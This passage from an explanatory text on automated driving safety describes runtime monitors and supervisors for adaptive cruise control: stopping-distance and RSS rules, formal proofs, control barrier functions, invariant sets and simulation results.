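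A driver could therefore stamp on the pedal to escape a collision and the car might not move, even though each feature is doing what its designers intended. In a simulation with both features installed, the monitor detected that the first feature's assumption no longer held. Testing either feature alone would have missed the conflict. Watanabe and colleagues think such monitors could also be useful after a car is sold, when an owner downloads software that the original designers never saw.

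A monitor can also check whether a mathematical proof about a model applies to the real software. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) studied the part of Autoware, an open-source driving system, that steers and accelerates the car along a planned trajectory. The software was too complicated to prove correct directly, so Ishii proved properties of a simplified model. The proof applies to the software only while the software's behaviour satisfies the model's conditions, so Ishii used an offline monitor to check those conditions in recordings from two simulators.

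Ishii set 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, and divided the recordings into short stretches, each leading to one target point. The results below use tolerances of 0.2 metres for position and 0.8 metres per second for speed.

| Result for each stretch | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Did not meet the starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Met all conditions and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
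| Broke a condition but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Met all conditions but missed the target | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Broke a condition and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The fourth row matters most for the monitor. At every tolerance Ishii tried, the car reached its target whenever the monitor found all the conditions satisfied. But the proof did not cover about 16 per cent of the stretches in the simple simulator and 23 per cent in the detailed one. The percentages exclude 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in the detailed one, which had no log to check because planning or control failed.

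### The limits of passive monitoring

AIT's *Runtime Monitoring*, guidance from an Austrian research institute, notes that a monitor can apply a rule only if it can observe every signal the rule uses. Reading existing network messages avoids changes to the prototype but limits the monitor to rules whose signals are already sent. Ishii had to modify Autoware because its steering controller did not publish the target speed that the monitor needed.

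Some conditions have no direct signal. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) tests monitors that work from embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a neural network converts camera images. On a simple simulated car, their verdicts matched those of a monitor that knew the car's true position more than 96 per cent of the time. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed events and false alarms, were only 0.80 to 0.85 out of 1. Overall agreement can be higher than the F1 score when events are rare, because it also counts the time when nothing happens and the monitors agree.

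The choice of rules matters as much as the choice of signals. Hawkins and Ryan, at the University of York, observe that designers often monitor whatever information is available or rely on engineering judgement alone. They propose deriving the monitor's checks from the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. For instance, if the argument relies on the brakes achieving a certain deceleration, the monitor should check that they do.

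Even with good signals and rules, a monitor can check only the drives it observes, so AIT warns that monitoring alone cannot show that a system is correct. Estimating how much a set of clean drives reveals about future ones requires statistics.

A passive monitor also does not prevent anything, however quickly it works. A car at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres before the monitor can report that headway has stayed too short for five seconds.

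## How does a supervisor decide when a cruise control must brake?

A vehicle ahead is moving and may brake at any moment, so the supervisor compares the car's stopping distance with that vehicle's. In the earlier example, the car's stopping distance was enough to judge a command because the wall did not move. If the car could still stop behind the other vehicle, even if that vehicle braked as hard as it can, the state is recoverable and the ACC may stay in control.

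The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that most countries have ratified, similarly requires drivers to keep enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows down or stops. As Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff point out in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, the convention does not define how long that distance is, but a supervisor needs a number.

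### The gap from two stopping distances

Let v be the car's own speed and u the speed of the vehicle ahead. If the vehicle ahead starts braking now at a rate B, it travels u²/(2B) before it stops. The car continues at speed v for a delay r, while its sensors, computer and brakes respond, and then brakes at a rate b. It travels vr + v²/(2b) in total. It stops behind the other vehicle if the gap is greater than

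vr + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the vehicle ahead at 25. The car starts braking after a delay of 0.5 seconds and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, while the vehicle ahead can brake at 8. The car covers 15 metres during the delay and 75 metres while braking. The vehicle ahead covers about 39 metres before it stops, so the required gap is about 51 metres.

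The required gap depends heavily on how hard the car can brake. If it can brake at only 5 metres per second squared instead of 6, its braking distance rises from 75 to 90 metres and the required gap rises from 51 to about 66 metres. A supervisor that still assumed 6 would let the ACC drive about 15 metres too close.

### When the cars come closest before they stop

The formula compares the places where the two vehicles come to rest. It can miss a collision that happens while both are still moving.

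Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, while the vehicle ahead is travelling at 20 and brakes at 4. Both start braking at the same moment. The car stops in 56.25 metres and the vehicle ahead in 50, so the formula gives a required gap of 6.25 metres. But the car is faster at first, so the gap shrinks until both vehicles are travelling at 10 metres per second, after 2.5 seconds. By then the car has covered 50 metres and the vehicle ahead only 37.5, so the car needs a gap of 12.5 metres. If it started 10 metres behind, the gap would satisfy the formula, but the vehicles would collide after about 1.4 seconds.

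Rizaldi and colleagues worked out when this happens, assuming no delay. The car must be faster than the vehicle ahead, brake harder and come to rest sooner. When all three conditions hold, the required gap is

(v − u)²/(2(b − B)),

which is 100/8, or 12.5 metres, in the example. Otherwise, comparing the stopping points is enough. The researchers proved this in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and used Isabelle to generate software that checks gaps in recorded traffic.

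A supervisor can avoid the second formula by assuming that the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car itself. The vehicles are then closest either at the start or when both have stopped. This simpler check is safe, but it requires a longer gap. In the example, it uses a braking rate of 8 instead of 4 for the vehicle ahead, which raises the required gap by almost 19 metres, to 31.25 metres.

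### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known version of the stopping-distance rule comes from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which requires that a car never cause an accident, given reasonable assumptions about other road users. RSS doesn't require that a car never be in an accident, because no car can guarantee that. On a busy motorway with cars on every side, for example, a car can't stop another from swerving into it.

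RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. The rule that matters most for an ACC is "Do not hit someone from behind." It sets a minimum distance and a "proper response", which the car must make when the gap is shorter than that distance. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the model, stresses that the condition uses only current values, such as the gap and speeds, yet guarantees safety afterwards.

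The RSS distance allows for the possibility that the car is speeding up when the vehicle ahead starts to brake. If the car may accelerate at up to A during the delay, the required gap is

vr + ½Ar² + (v + Ar)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

If the car in the first example accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it reaches 31 metres per second before it starts to brake, and the required gap rises from 51 to about 56 metres. Allowing for this acceleration is useful when supervising an experimental ACC, which may be accelerating when it should not. The safe-distance rule that Zapridou and colleagues monitored in CARLA has the same form.

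When the gap becomes too short, the car may still accelerate at up to A during the delay r. It must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the gap is too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following these rules never hits the vehicle ahead, provided that vehicle does not reverse or brake harder than B. The vehicles cannot collide while the gap is safe, and whenever it becomes too short, this braking response keeps them apart until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

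When several vehicles are nearby, the car can calculate an acceleration limit for each and apply the lowest. This keeps the calculation simple because the car never has to evaluate combinations of vehicles.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) shows how the rule fits into the Simplex architecture. The decision logic switches to the fallback when the distance condition fails, and the fallback carries out the proper response. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule for cars travelling in the same direction and a related rule for cars driving towards each other, which requires both cars to brake.

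The original proof also assumes that the car brakes less sharply than the vehicle ahead might. Koopman, Osyk and Weast dropped this assumption in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) and found the mid-braking collisions described above. Their corrected formula also accounts for the car's response delay. If the car in the 12.5-metre example takes half a second to respond, comparing stopping points gives 21.25 metres, but the car needs 23.5 metres.

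### Choosing the braking figures

The proof holds only if the braking figures are right, and the supervisor cannot measure the brakes of the vehicle ahead. A high value of B covers more vehicles but lengthens the gap. If the supervisor assumes that the vehicle ahead can stop instantly, the gap grows from 56 metres to about 95. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this rule would keep traffic from flowing normally, and they want regulators to set reasonable values.

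Koopman and colleagues show that it is hard to find values that always hold. The owner of the vehicle ahead may have fitted better brakes or tyres. The car's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn. In a tight bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for braking. A downhill slope of 5 per cent reduces both vehicles' braking by about 0.5 metres per second squared, which raises the 51 metres in the first example to about 55.

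If the supervisor always assumed the worst values, the car would have to keep the gap needed on an icy hill even on a flat, dry road. Koopman and colleagues doubt that people would want to use such a car. They propose dividing the driving conditions into many small sets, each with its own strict limits. The proof then holds within each set, provided the car has correctly recognised which set it is in. This is still an assumption, but it is easier to examine.

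### Covering the time until the next check

As in the wall example, a supervisor that has approved a command cannot intervene until its next check, so the delay r in the formula must include the time between checks. If sensing and braking take 0.5 seconds and the supervisor checks every 0.1 seconds, r is 0.6 seconds, and the RSS distance in the example rises from 56 to about 60 metres.

In 2011, six years before RSS, Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, published a formal proof that makes this reasoning explicit. In their model, a following car may have to wait up to ε seconds for new information about the vehicle ahead. The proof uses two distances:

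- The smaller distance, v²/(2b) − u²/(2B), is enough if both cars brake now. The gap must always exceed it.
- The larger distance also allows the following car to accelerate at up to A for ε seconds before it brakes. The car may choose its acceleration freely only if the gap exceeds this distance.

With the first example's speeds and braking rates, and with ε = 0.5 seconds and A = 2 metres per second squared, the distances are about 36 and 56 metres. If the gap is 60 metres, the car may do anything its engine and brakes allow. At 45 metres it must brake, although it is not yet in danger. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the larger distance equals the RSS distance, with ε in place of the response time r.

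The proof holds whichever permitted acceleration the car chooses, so it also covers an experimental adaptive cruise control with a switching or correcting supervisor that enforces the limits.

### From two cars to a motorway

Safety for two cars does not automatically mean safety for a line of them. A car in the middle might be trapped between one that brakes and one that accelerates. Reaction delays might also add up along the line until somebody crashes. Loos and colleagues therefore built the proof in four stages:

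1. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that one car can follow another without a collision.
2. They extended the result to any number of cars in a lane, showing that each car stays safely behind all those ahead of it, not just the nearest.
3. They allowed cars to enter and leave the lane.
4. They combined any number of lanes into a motorway, where a car changing lanes occupies both lanes for a while.

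The later stages do not depend on the details of the cruise control, so engineers who change it have to repeat only the proof for two cars.

The model is simpler than a real motorway. The lanes are straight, a chosen acceleration takes effect at once, and the cars have no length, although length is easy to add. Sensor readings are accurate and arrive within ε seconds. Loos and colleagues left sensor errors and curved lanes to later work.

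A longer ε is easier to achieve but requires a longer gap. In the example, raising ε from 0.5 to 1 second increases the larger distance from 56 to about 77 metres. In *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*, Loos, Witmer and colleagues studied this trade-off for cars that exchange information by radio. With a longer timeout, an update is more likely to arrive in time, but the car can't accelerate as hard while it waits.

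The motorway proof also assumes that every car follows the rules, including one that a car may enter a lane only if it leaves a safe gap in front and behind. Human drivers often leave smaller gaps, so a supervisor for ordinary traffic needs a rule for cut-ins.

### A cruise control that allows for cut-ins

Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek at the Technical University of Munich designed an ACC with such a rule. Their design, described in *Provably-Correct and Comfortable Adaptive Cruise Control*, combines an unverified "nominal" controller with a verified emergency controller. They wanted the car to be comfortable as well as safe, because earlier designs with safety proofs either braked fully when another driver cut in or did not specify how to respond.

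The nominal controller uses optimisation to plan the next six seconds of motion, assuming that the vehicle ahead keeps its present speed. It is designed to keep a suitable gap while limiting jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because passengers notice sudden changes. As in Simplex, engineers can replace this controller without repeating the safety proof.

The safety check works like the simple design that Hsu and colleagues describe. It runs every 0.1 seconds and uses an emergency stop as the fallback. The nominal controller stays in control if the car would still come to rest behind the vehicle ahead were that vehicle to brake fully from the start of the cycle. Otherwise the car starts the emergency stop it verified in the previous cycle.

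The check assumes that the car can brake at 10 metres per second squared and the vehicle ahead at 10.5. Because the vehicle ahead can brake harder, comparing stopping points is enough. The check also makes several allowances for uncertainty:

- It uses the nearest position and the lowest speed that the vehicle ahead might have, given the possible measurement errors.
- It assumes that the car's actual acceleration may be up to 0.75 metres per second squared higher than commanded, so the car may brake less than it should. The researchers chose this value after more than 50 runs with a detailed simulation of the braking system.
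- It limits the car's speed so that the car can stop within its sensor range, which was 200 metres in the tests.

The 0.75 figure is an estimate from simulations, not a proven limit. A real braking system could have a larger error, and then the guarantee would not hold.

The supervisor calculates a safe acceleration for every relevant vehicle in the lane and uses the lowest. It checks more than the nearest vehicle because a van ahead may swerve around a stationary car, and the car following the van must then respond to the stationary one. The supervisor ignores vehicles that provably cannot matter, such as one that is farther ahead and moving faster than a vehicle in between.

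### Braking gradually

The emergency stop builds up gradually. In the next cycle, the supervisor looks for a new safe plan from the car's current state. If it finds one, the nominal controller takes over again, often before the passengers have felt much braking.

Braking gradually is more comfortable, but it lengthens the stopping distance. A car travelling at 30 metres per second stops in 45 metres if it immediately brakes at 10 metres per second squared, but needs about 60 metres if the braking takes one second to build up evenly to that level. The supervisor accounts for this build-up when it calculates the stopping point, so it has to start braking earlier.

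### What happens after a cut-in

When another vehicle cuts in, the gap can become unsafe even if the cruise control is working correctly. Full braking would restore the gap quickly, but it would be unpleasant and could endanger the vehicles behind. Althoff and colleagues instead give the car a limited time to restore a safe gap. The designers choose this time limit according to the speeds and distance at the moment of the cut-in.

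The car first looks for a comfortable way to meet the deadline. If there is none, it drops the limits on jerk. If a collision is already unavoidable, it brakes fully to reduce the force of the impact.

The deadline for restoring the gap holds only if the vehicle that cut in does not brake harder than a set limit, which was 2 metres per second squared in the tests. If it brakes harder, the car behind may take longer to restore the gap, or may hit that vehicle. The proof therefore gives weaker protection just after a cut-in than during normal following. Althoff and colleagues' claim that their ACC never causes an accident excludes collisions that result from another driver's unsafe cut-in.

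### Tests in simulation and with drivers

The team first tried the ACC in two simulated traffic situations from CommonRoad, a collection of test scenarios for automated driving. In one, another vehicle cut in. In the other, the emergency controller took over because the nominal controller was about to let the gap become too short. Each time, the car restored a safe gap and returned to the nominal controller. In the cut-in scenario, with up to eight vehicles in sensor range, each calculation took less than 0.01 seconds, well within the 0.1-second cycle.

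Thirty-one people then tried the system in a driving simulator at BMW, steering while the ACC controlled the speed. They also tried the simulator's existing ACC, which aimed for the gap that German traffic rules recommend (in metres, half the speed in kilometres per hour). They rated both systems from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and the table shows the average ratings.

| Situation | Feeling of safety, Munich ACC | Feeling of safety, existing ACC | Comfort, Munich ACC | Comfort, existing ACC |
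|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes fully | 4.16 | 4.13 | 3.87 | 3.58 |
| Van swerves to reveal a stationary vehicle | 4.19 | 3.58 | 4.16 | 2.52 |
| Aggressive cut-in | 3.68 | 3.06 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Smooth cut-in | 4.94 | 3.97 | 4.68 | 2.19 |
| Approach to a traffic jam at top speed | 2.32 | 1.97 | 2.10 | 1.87 |

The Munich ACC had the higher average rating in all ten comparisons. The differences in the feeling of safety were statistically significant in every situation except the first, and those in comfort were significant for the hidden vehicle and the two cut-ins. However, Althoff and colleagues made ten comparisons, which raises the chance that some differences are accidental. Only three would remain significant after a strict correction for this: comfort with the hidden vehicle, and both ratings for the smooth cut-in.

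The existing ACC considered only one vehicle ahead and had no special handling for cut-ins. The Munich system's largest advantages came in situations where these limitations matter, so the study does not isolate the effect of adding a safety check. The simulator did not move, so participants could not feel the braking they rated for comfort. The results suggest that a supervised ACC need not annoy its passengers, but they do not measure how well it prevents crashes on a real road.

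In the traffic jam, about three-quarters of the participants wanted to intervene with either system, and most thought the car braked late. A car can brake early enough for a safety proof to hold and still alarm the driver. If the driver then brakes, the test no longer shows what the ACC would have done.

### Do safe gaps invite cut-ins?

A common objection is that keeping a safe distance leaves so much room that other drivers will move into the gap. The car then drops back to restore it, and another driver moves in. On this view, a shorter gap might be safer in practice, even though it breaks the rule.

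Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, tested the objection on recordings of 2,442 vehicles on Lankershim Boulevard in Los Angeles and 6,101 on US Highway 101. They asked how often the recorded gaps would have been safe if each car had kept the same speed and position but reacted as quickly as an automated car. They assumed that every vehicle could brake at 8 metres per second squared, with a delay of 2 seconds for a human driver, including the time to build up full braking, and 0.3 seconds for an automated car.

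| Share of gaps that were unsafe | Human delay | Machine delay |
|---|---|---|
| Following in lane, boulevard | 51.63% | 3.26% |
| Following in lane, highway | 61.02% | 1.09% |
| Just after another vehicle merged, boulevard | 48.29% | 10.62% |
| Just after another vehicle merged, highway | 78.60% | 14.12% |

The figures leave out gaps more than five times the safe distance. They show that an automated car could usually follow as closely as people already do and still be safe, so it would not have to leave an unusually large space that might attract other drivers. Althoff and Lösch also found that many drivers moved into gaps that were already too short for a human, so a short gap would not reliably keep them out.

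The reply depends heavily on the assumption that all vehicles brake equally well. Under that assumption, the automated car's safe distance is only 9 metres when it and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 30 metres per second. If the automated car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared while the vehicle ahead can brake at 8, the safe distance rises to about 28 metres, and more of the recorded gaps would be unsafe. The recordings also cannot show how drivers would react to a real automated car, for example if they learned that it always gives way.

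Safe gaps can also take up less road than the gaps drivers are supposed to leave. With the braking rates and 0.5-second delay of the first example, two cars at 30 metres per second need a gap of about 34 metres, while the German recommendation for that speed is 54 metres. If each car is five metres long, a lane can carry about 2,800 cars an hour with the shorter gap and 1,800 with the longer one. If a wet road halves both cars' braking rates, the required gap rises to about 53 metres, only slightly less than the recommendation.

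## Can a supervisor correct a command instead of replacing it?

The Munich ACC replaces an unsafe command with an emergency stop. A correcting supervisor instead applies the closest safe command, so it must determine the whole range of safe commands in each cycle, not just check whether one fallback would still work.

### Controlled invariant sets

Engineers can derive that range from a controlled invariant set of vehicle states. Li, Li and Kolmanovsky (2023), in *A Unified Safety Protection and Extension Governor*, write the next state as f(x, u, w), where x is the present state, u the command and w the disturbance. A set S is controlled invariant if every x in S has an allowed command u for which f(x, u, w) is also in S for every w in the model. The next state then has such a command too, so the vehicle can stay in S indefinitely.

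If every state in S also satisfies the safety rule, the supervisor can use S as its safe set. The safe commands are then those certain to keep the next state in S.

In Li and colleagues' car-following example, the gap must stay between 10 and 20 metres. The car can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared and the vehicle ahead at up to 1. If both brake fully, the closing speed falls by 1 metre per second each second, so removing a closing speed of c uses up c²/2 metres of the gap. At 4 metres per second that is 8 metres, so the car needs a gap of about 18 metres to keep the 10-metre minimum.

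A 15-metre gap closing at 4 metres per second therefore satisfies the rule but lies outside the invariant set. Even with full braking, the gap can fall below 10 metres after about 1.6 seconds. At a closing speed of 2 metres per second, the car would need a gap of only 12 metres, so it could still brake in time.

The example is deliberately simple and, unlike the stopping-distance rule, tracks only the gap and the difference in speed. The vehicle ahead therefore never comes to rest in the model, and no gap would be safe if that vehicle could brake harder than the car.

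### When the car is already outside the set

A sensor fault, or a vehicle ahead that brakes harder than the model allows, can put the car outside the invariant set. No command is then guaranteed to bring it back in the next step, so an optimisation program that requires such a command has no solution.

Li and colleagues' supervisor, which they call a governor, then tries to delay the violation for as long as possible. It uses a series of larger sets. From any state in the set Xₖ, the car can obey the limits for at least k more steps, even in the worst case. The governor chooses a command that takes the car into the reachable set with the largest k. The extra time gives the vehicle ahead a chance to stop braking or another system a chance to respond.

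In the 15-metre example, each step lasts 0.25 seconds. At the start, the governor could guarantee that the next state would be in X₅, so the limits would hold through the sixth step. It braked fully throughout, and the gap fell below 10 metres at the seventh step. No other command could have delayed this, because the simulated vehicle ahead also braked at its limit the whole time. In another run, for five steps, the vehicle ahead changed speed faster than the model allowed. This pushed the car out of the invariant set, and the governor brought it back afterwards.

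Trying the sets one at a time took an average of 2.18 seconds per step on a laptop, almost nine times the length of the step. Li and colleagues combined the attempts into one optimisation program that penalises early violations much more heavily than late ones. The combined program took 46.5 milliseconds. The only evidence is three simulated runs in which the ACC always requested zero acceleration. They illustrate the method but do not show how the governor would work with a real cruise control.

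### Control barrier functions

Computing an invariant set can be slow. A control barrier function describes the safe set with a formula, h, which is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The supervisor limits how fast h may fall.

This approach reached cruise control in 2014 with Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*. They used the rule that the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour, the same rule that the existing ACC in the BMW simulator followed. In metres and seconds, it gives

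h = gap − 1.8 × speed.

Let v be the car's speed, u the speed of the vehicle ahead and a the car's acceleration. Then h changes at a rate of (u − v) − 1.8a. A simple form of the barrier condition requires this rate to be at least −γh, where γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all. If h starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−γt) after t seconds, so it never reaches zero. Rearranging the condition gives a limit on the acceleration:

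a ≤ (γh − (v − u))/1.8.

Suppose the gap is 60 metres, the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the vehicle ahead at 25, and γ is 0.5 per second. Then h is 60 − 54, or 6, and the limit is (3 − 5)/1.8, or about −1.1 metres per second squared. If the ACC commands a constant speed, the supervisor brakes at 1.1. If the ACC commands braking at 2, the supervisor passes the command through unchanged. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed and the ACC continues to command a constant speed, the braking peaks at about 1.2 metres per second squared and eases to 0.5 after four seconds.

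The value of γ determines how early the car brakes. In the same situation, the supervisor would require braking at 2.1 metres per second squared with γ at 0.2, but would allow acceleration of up to 0.6 metres per second squared with γ at 1.

Ames and colleagues used a slightly different condition. They defined a second function, B, which grows to infinity as h approaches zero, and required B to rise no faster than γ/B. If B is 1/h, then h can fall no faster than γh³, so the limit hardly affects a car far from the edge and tightens sharply near it. A later journal version, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), also covers "zeroing" barrier functions, which use h directly.

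The 2014 controller finds the acceleration by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a squared quantity subject to linear limits. The safe gap is a hard limit, while the driver's set speed is a goal that the car may miss. Engineers can also use the same limit to correct a separate controller. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* applies this correction to lane keeping and ACC together, including existing controllers available only as black boxes. The solution to its quadratic program is an explicit formula, so the car does not need a numerical solver.

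### The problem of limited brakes

The barrier condition can require harder braking than the car can produce. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 54 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 10. Then h is zero and the closing speed is 20 metres per second, so the condition requires braking at 20/1.8, or about 11 metres per second squared. The assumed maximum for the Munich ACC was 10. A comfortable ACC brakes far less hard, and Ames and colleagues set the limit at 0.3 g, or about 2.9. No acceleration then satisfies both the barrier condition and the braking limit.

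They added another barrier function that reserves room to slow to the speed of the vehicle ahead at the permitted braking rate b:

h = gap − 1.8v − (v − u)²/(2b).

In the example, the last term is 68 metres, so the required gap is 122 metres instead of 54. This is more than necessary, because the car needs less headway as it slows down. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, about 91 metres would be enough.

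In simulation, the car started 100 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 13.9 metres per second. With only the original barrier function, it kept the required gap but exceeded the 0.3 g limit when accelerating and braking. The additional function kept the car within every limit, but made it brake earlier and follow at a greater distance.

The vehicle ahead never changed speed in this work, but the 2016 journal version removed that restriction. The braking limit can also change during a drive, for example when rain starts. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) adapts the barrier function to limits that vary over time.

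### Computing a set that respects the limits

Engineers can also build the brake limits into the calculation of the safe set from the start. Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues (2016), in *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control*, did this for an ACC that could brake at up to 0.3 g and accelerate at up to 0.2 g. The calculation begins with all states that obey the rule, in this case a headway of at least one second. It keeps only the states from which some permitted force is certain to keep the car in the set half a second later. Some of these states may fail the same test on the smaller set, so the calculation repeats until no more are removed. The remaining states form a controlled invariant set.

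Nilsson and colleagues did the calculation in two ways. One described the set by linear inequalities and took 1 minute and 50 seconds on a desktop computer. The other divided the possible speeds and gaps into a fine grid, which took 70 hours to prepare and another 18 hours to solve. Both calculations happen before the drive, so in the car the supervisor only looks up the permitted forces and picks one.

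The result depends on assumptions about the vehicle ahead. The main calculation assumed that it never exceeds 20 metres per second or brakes harder than 0.97 metres per second squared, which is gentle. When the researchers allowed speeds up to 35 metres per second and braking up to 3 metres per second squared, the safe set shrank. They also assumed that no vehicle cuts in so close that the new state falls outside the set, since no controller can prevent every such collision.

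The team designed the controllers using a much simpler model, then tested them in CarSim, an industry simulator whose vehicle model has more than 30 continuous state variables. In the test, a vehicle cut in 30 metres ahead and slowed down, and both controllers stayed within all the limits.

They then used the sets to supervise a crude adaptive cruise controller (ACC), which they treated as a black box. By itself, this ACC broke both the force limit and the one-second headway rule. The supervisor chose the permitted force that changed the car's motion least. With either version of the set, the car stayed within both limits and the ACC regained control after the critical phase. The test covers only one controller in one traffic situation. The team also ran the controllers on radio-controlled cars.

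### Trying several fallbacks at once

The calculation by Nilsson and colleagues works because an ACC has few variables: the car's speed, the gap and the speed of the vehicle ahead. A car that can also steer, on a road whose grip may change, has too many variables for this calculation. One alternative is to build the barrier function during the drive by simulating a fallback maneuver for a few seconds. The function's value is then the smallest safety margin along the simulated path. But the result depends on which fallback is simulated, and braking may not be enough on ice.

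Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, simulate several fallback policies in parallel. In each cycle, their supervisor works as follows:

1. It simulates every policy in the library and finds the smallest safety margin along each path.
2. For each policy that stays safe, it calculates which commands satisfy the barrier condition based on that path.
3. It selects the policy that leaves the widest range of commands.
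4. Within that range, it applies the command closest to the planner's request.

The chosen policy only sets the limits, so the planner still determines the car's motion within them. The library can include the planner's own policy, which helps avoid needless corrections when the planner is behaving safely. If no policy leaves a usable command, the supervisor directly applies the policy with the largest margin, as a best effort without a guarantee.

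A simulated path that stays clear for three seconds may still end in a state from which nothing is safe. Kim and colleagues prove lasting safety only when every policy ends in a known invariant set, each policy's margin is a valid barrier function, and the road and obstacles do not change in unforeseen ways. The method is meant for changing conditions, which can break these assumptions. The supervisor also relies on perception to supply obstacle positions with suitable safety margins.

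A separate theorem covers how many policies the library needs. Suppose some manoeuvre would keep the car at least two metres outside the forbidden area around an obstacle. If the library contains a policy whose path always stays less than two metres from that manoeuvre, that policy is also safe. Narrower escape routes therefore require policies whose paths are closer together. The supervisor does not measure this spacing while it runs.

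### The black-ice test

Kim and colleagues simulated a three-lane highway with a patch of black ice, where the tyres had a quarter of their normal grip. One or two obstacles blocked lanes within the patch. The supervisor learned about the ice only when the car reached it. The researchers left obstacle avoidance out of the driving controller so that every avoidance manoeuvre had to come from the supervisor. The library contained braking, a lane change to each side and the driving controller itself.

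The table compares this supervisor with four designs that used a single fallback and two that, like this one, used several. A failure is a collision or a moment when the program found no valid command. Each figure comes from 100 trials at 10 metres per second.

| Fallbacks and selection rule | Failures | Average computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Braking only (four designs) | 62–78% | 0.2–23 ms |
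| Left lane change only (four designs) | 30–76% | 0.2–23 ms |
| Right lane change only (four designs) | 14–82% | 0.2–23 ms |
| Several, older method with an optimisation for each | 0% | 494 ms |
| Several, choosing the smallest change to the command | 34% | 19 ms |
| Several, choosing the widest range of commands | 0% | 6 ms |

With a quarter of the grip, a car needs about four times the distance to stop, which explains why braking alone failed so often. The older multiple-fallback method also had no failures, but it took nearly ten times as long as the 0.05 seconds between the driving controller's updates.

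The variant in the fifth row applied minimal deviation by choosing the smallest immediate change. It was otherwise the same as the new supervisor, yet it failed in a third of the trials. Kim and colleagues suggest that small changes can let the vehicle continue until it has too little room to escape. The difference was larger in a simulated hospital corridor, where a robot had to move into a side room to let stretchers pass. The supervisor that chose the widest range succeeded in 86 of 100 cases, compared with one for the variant that chose the smallest change.

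These tests favour a library because the researchers designed the conditions to invalidate a fallback that was safe at the start. Kim and colleagues ran the highway test at only 36 kilometres per hour and did not test higher speeds. By the formula for failure-free driving, 100 trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3 per cent. The hardware tests used a small rover moving among three people and a quadrotor avoiding virtual obstacles, both in a laboratory with a motion-capture system, so the method has not yet been tested on a full-sized car.

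### Correction compared with switching

The example with a 60-metre gap shows why correction usually gives a smoother ride. If the ACC holds its speed, h reaches zero after 1.2 seconds. A switching supervisor whose fallback brakes at 3 m/s² could wait until almost that moment, because braking that hard makes h rise again. Passengers would feel no braking for about a second, then 3 m/s². With the barrier condition, braking starts at once and peaks at 1.2 m/s². The drawback is that the supervisor intervenes earlier, which is needless if the ACC was about to brake anyway.

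The two approaches need similar computing power in simple cases. A correcting supervisor for an ACC only takes the lower of two accelerations, while a switching supervisor simulates one emergency stop. With more variables, correction usually requires a numerical solver, which can be slow when no solution exists. Li and colleagues cite this delay as a main reason that trying their sets one by one was slow. A supervisor that must act within a tenth of a second needs a command ready in case the solver does not finish in time.

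Switching is generally easier to prove safe than correction. For switching, engineers must show that one fallback works from every state in the safe set and that the switch happens in time. For correction, they must show that every state in the set has a permitted command within the limits of the brakes, and they must trust the solver. As with the stopping-distance rule, they must also allow for the time between checks. At the edge of the safe set, a vehicle ahead that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can reduce h by up to four centimetres in a tenth of a second, so the supervisor needs at least that much margin.

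A car can use both methods. The ACC designed by Nilsson and colleagues stays within comfortable braking limits, and its invariant set shows where comfortable braking is no longer enough. A supervisor can correct commands while the car is inside that set and hand over to an emergency controller that can brake fully when the car leaves it.

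## How does a supervisor check a whole planned trajectory?

Most of the supervisors described so far judge one command at a time. A trajectory specifies where the car should be, how fast it should be going and how sharply it should be turning at each moment over several seconds, so the supervisor can check the whole plan before the car starts to follow it.

Checking during the drive also avoids an impossible amount of testing beforehand, because the supervisor has to check only the scene the car is in. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff use 63 variables to describe a scene with ten other road users and five lanes. If each variable can take 20 values, there are about 10⁸² different scenes.

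A complete check covers five points:

1. The input data and the trajectory are valid.
2. The car is physically able to drive the trajectory.
3. The trajectory stays on the road.
4. It keeps clear of the positions that other road users may occupy.
5. A safe continuation exists from the point where the car would next need one.

### Where the list of checks comes from

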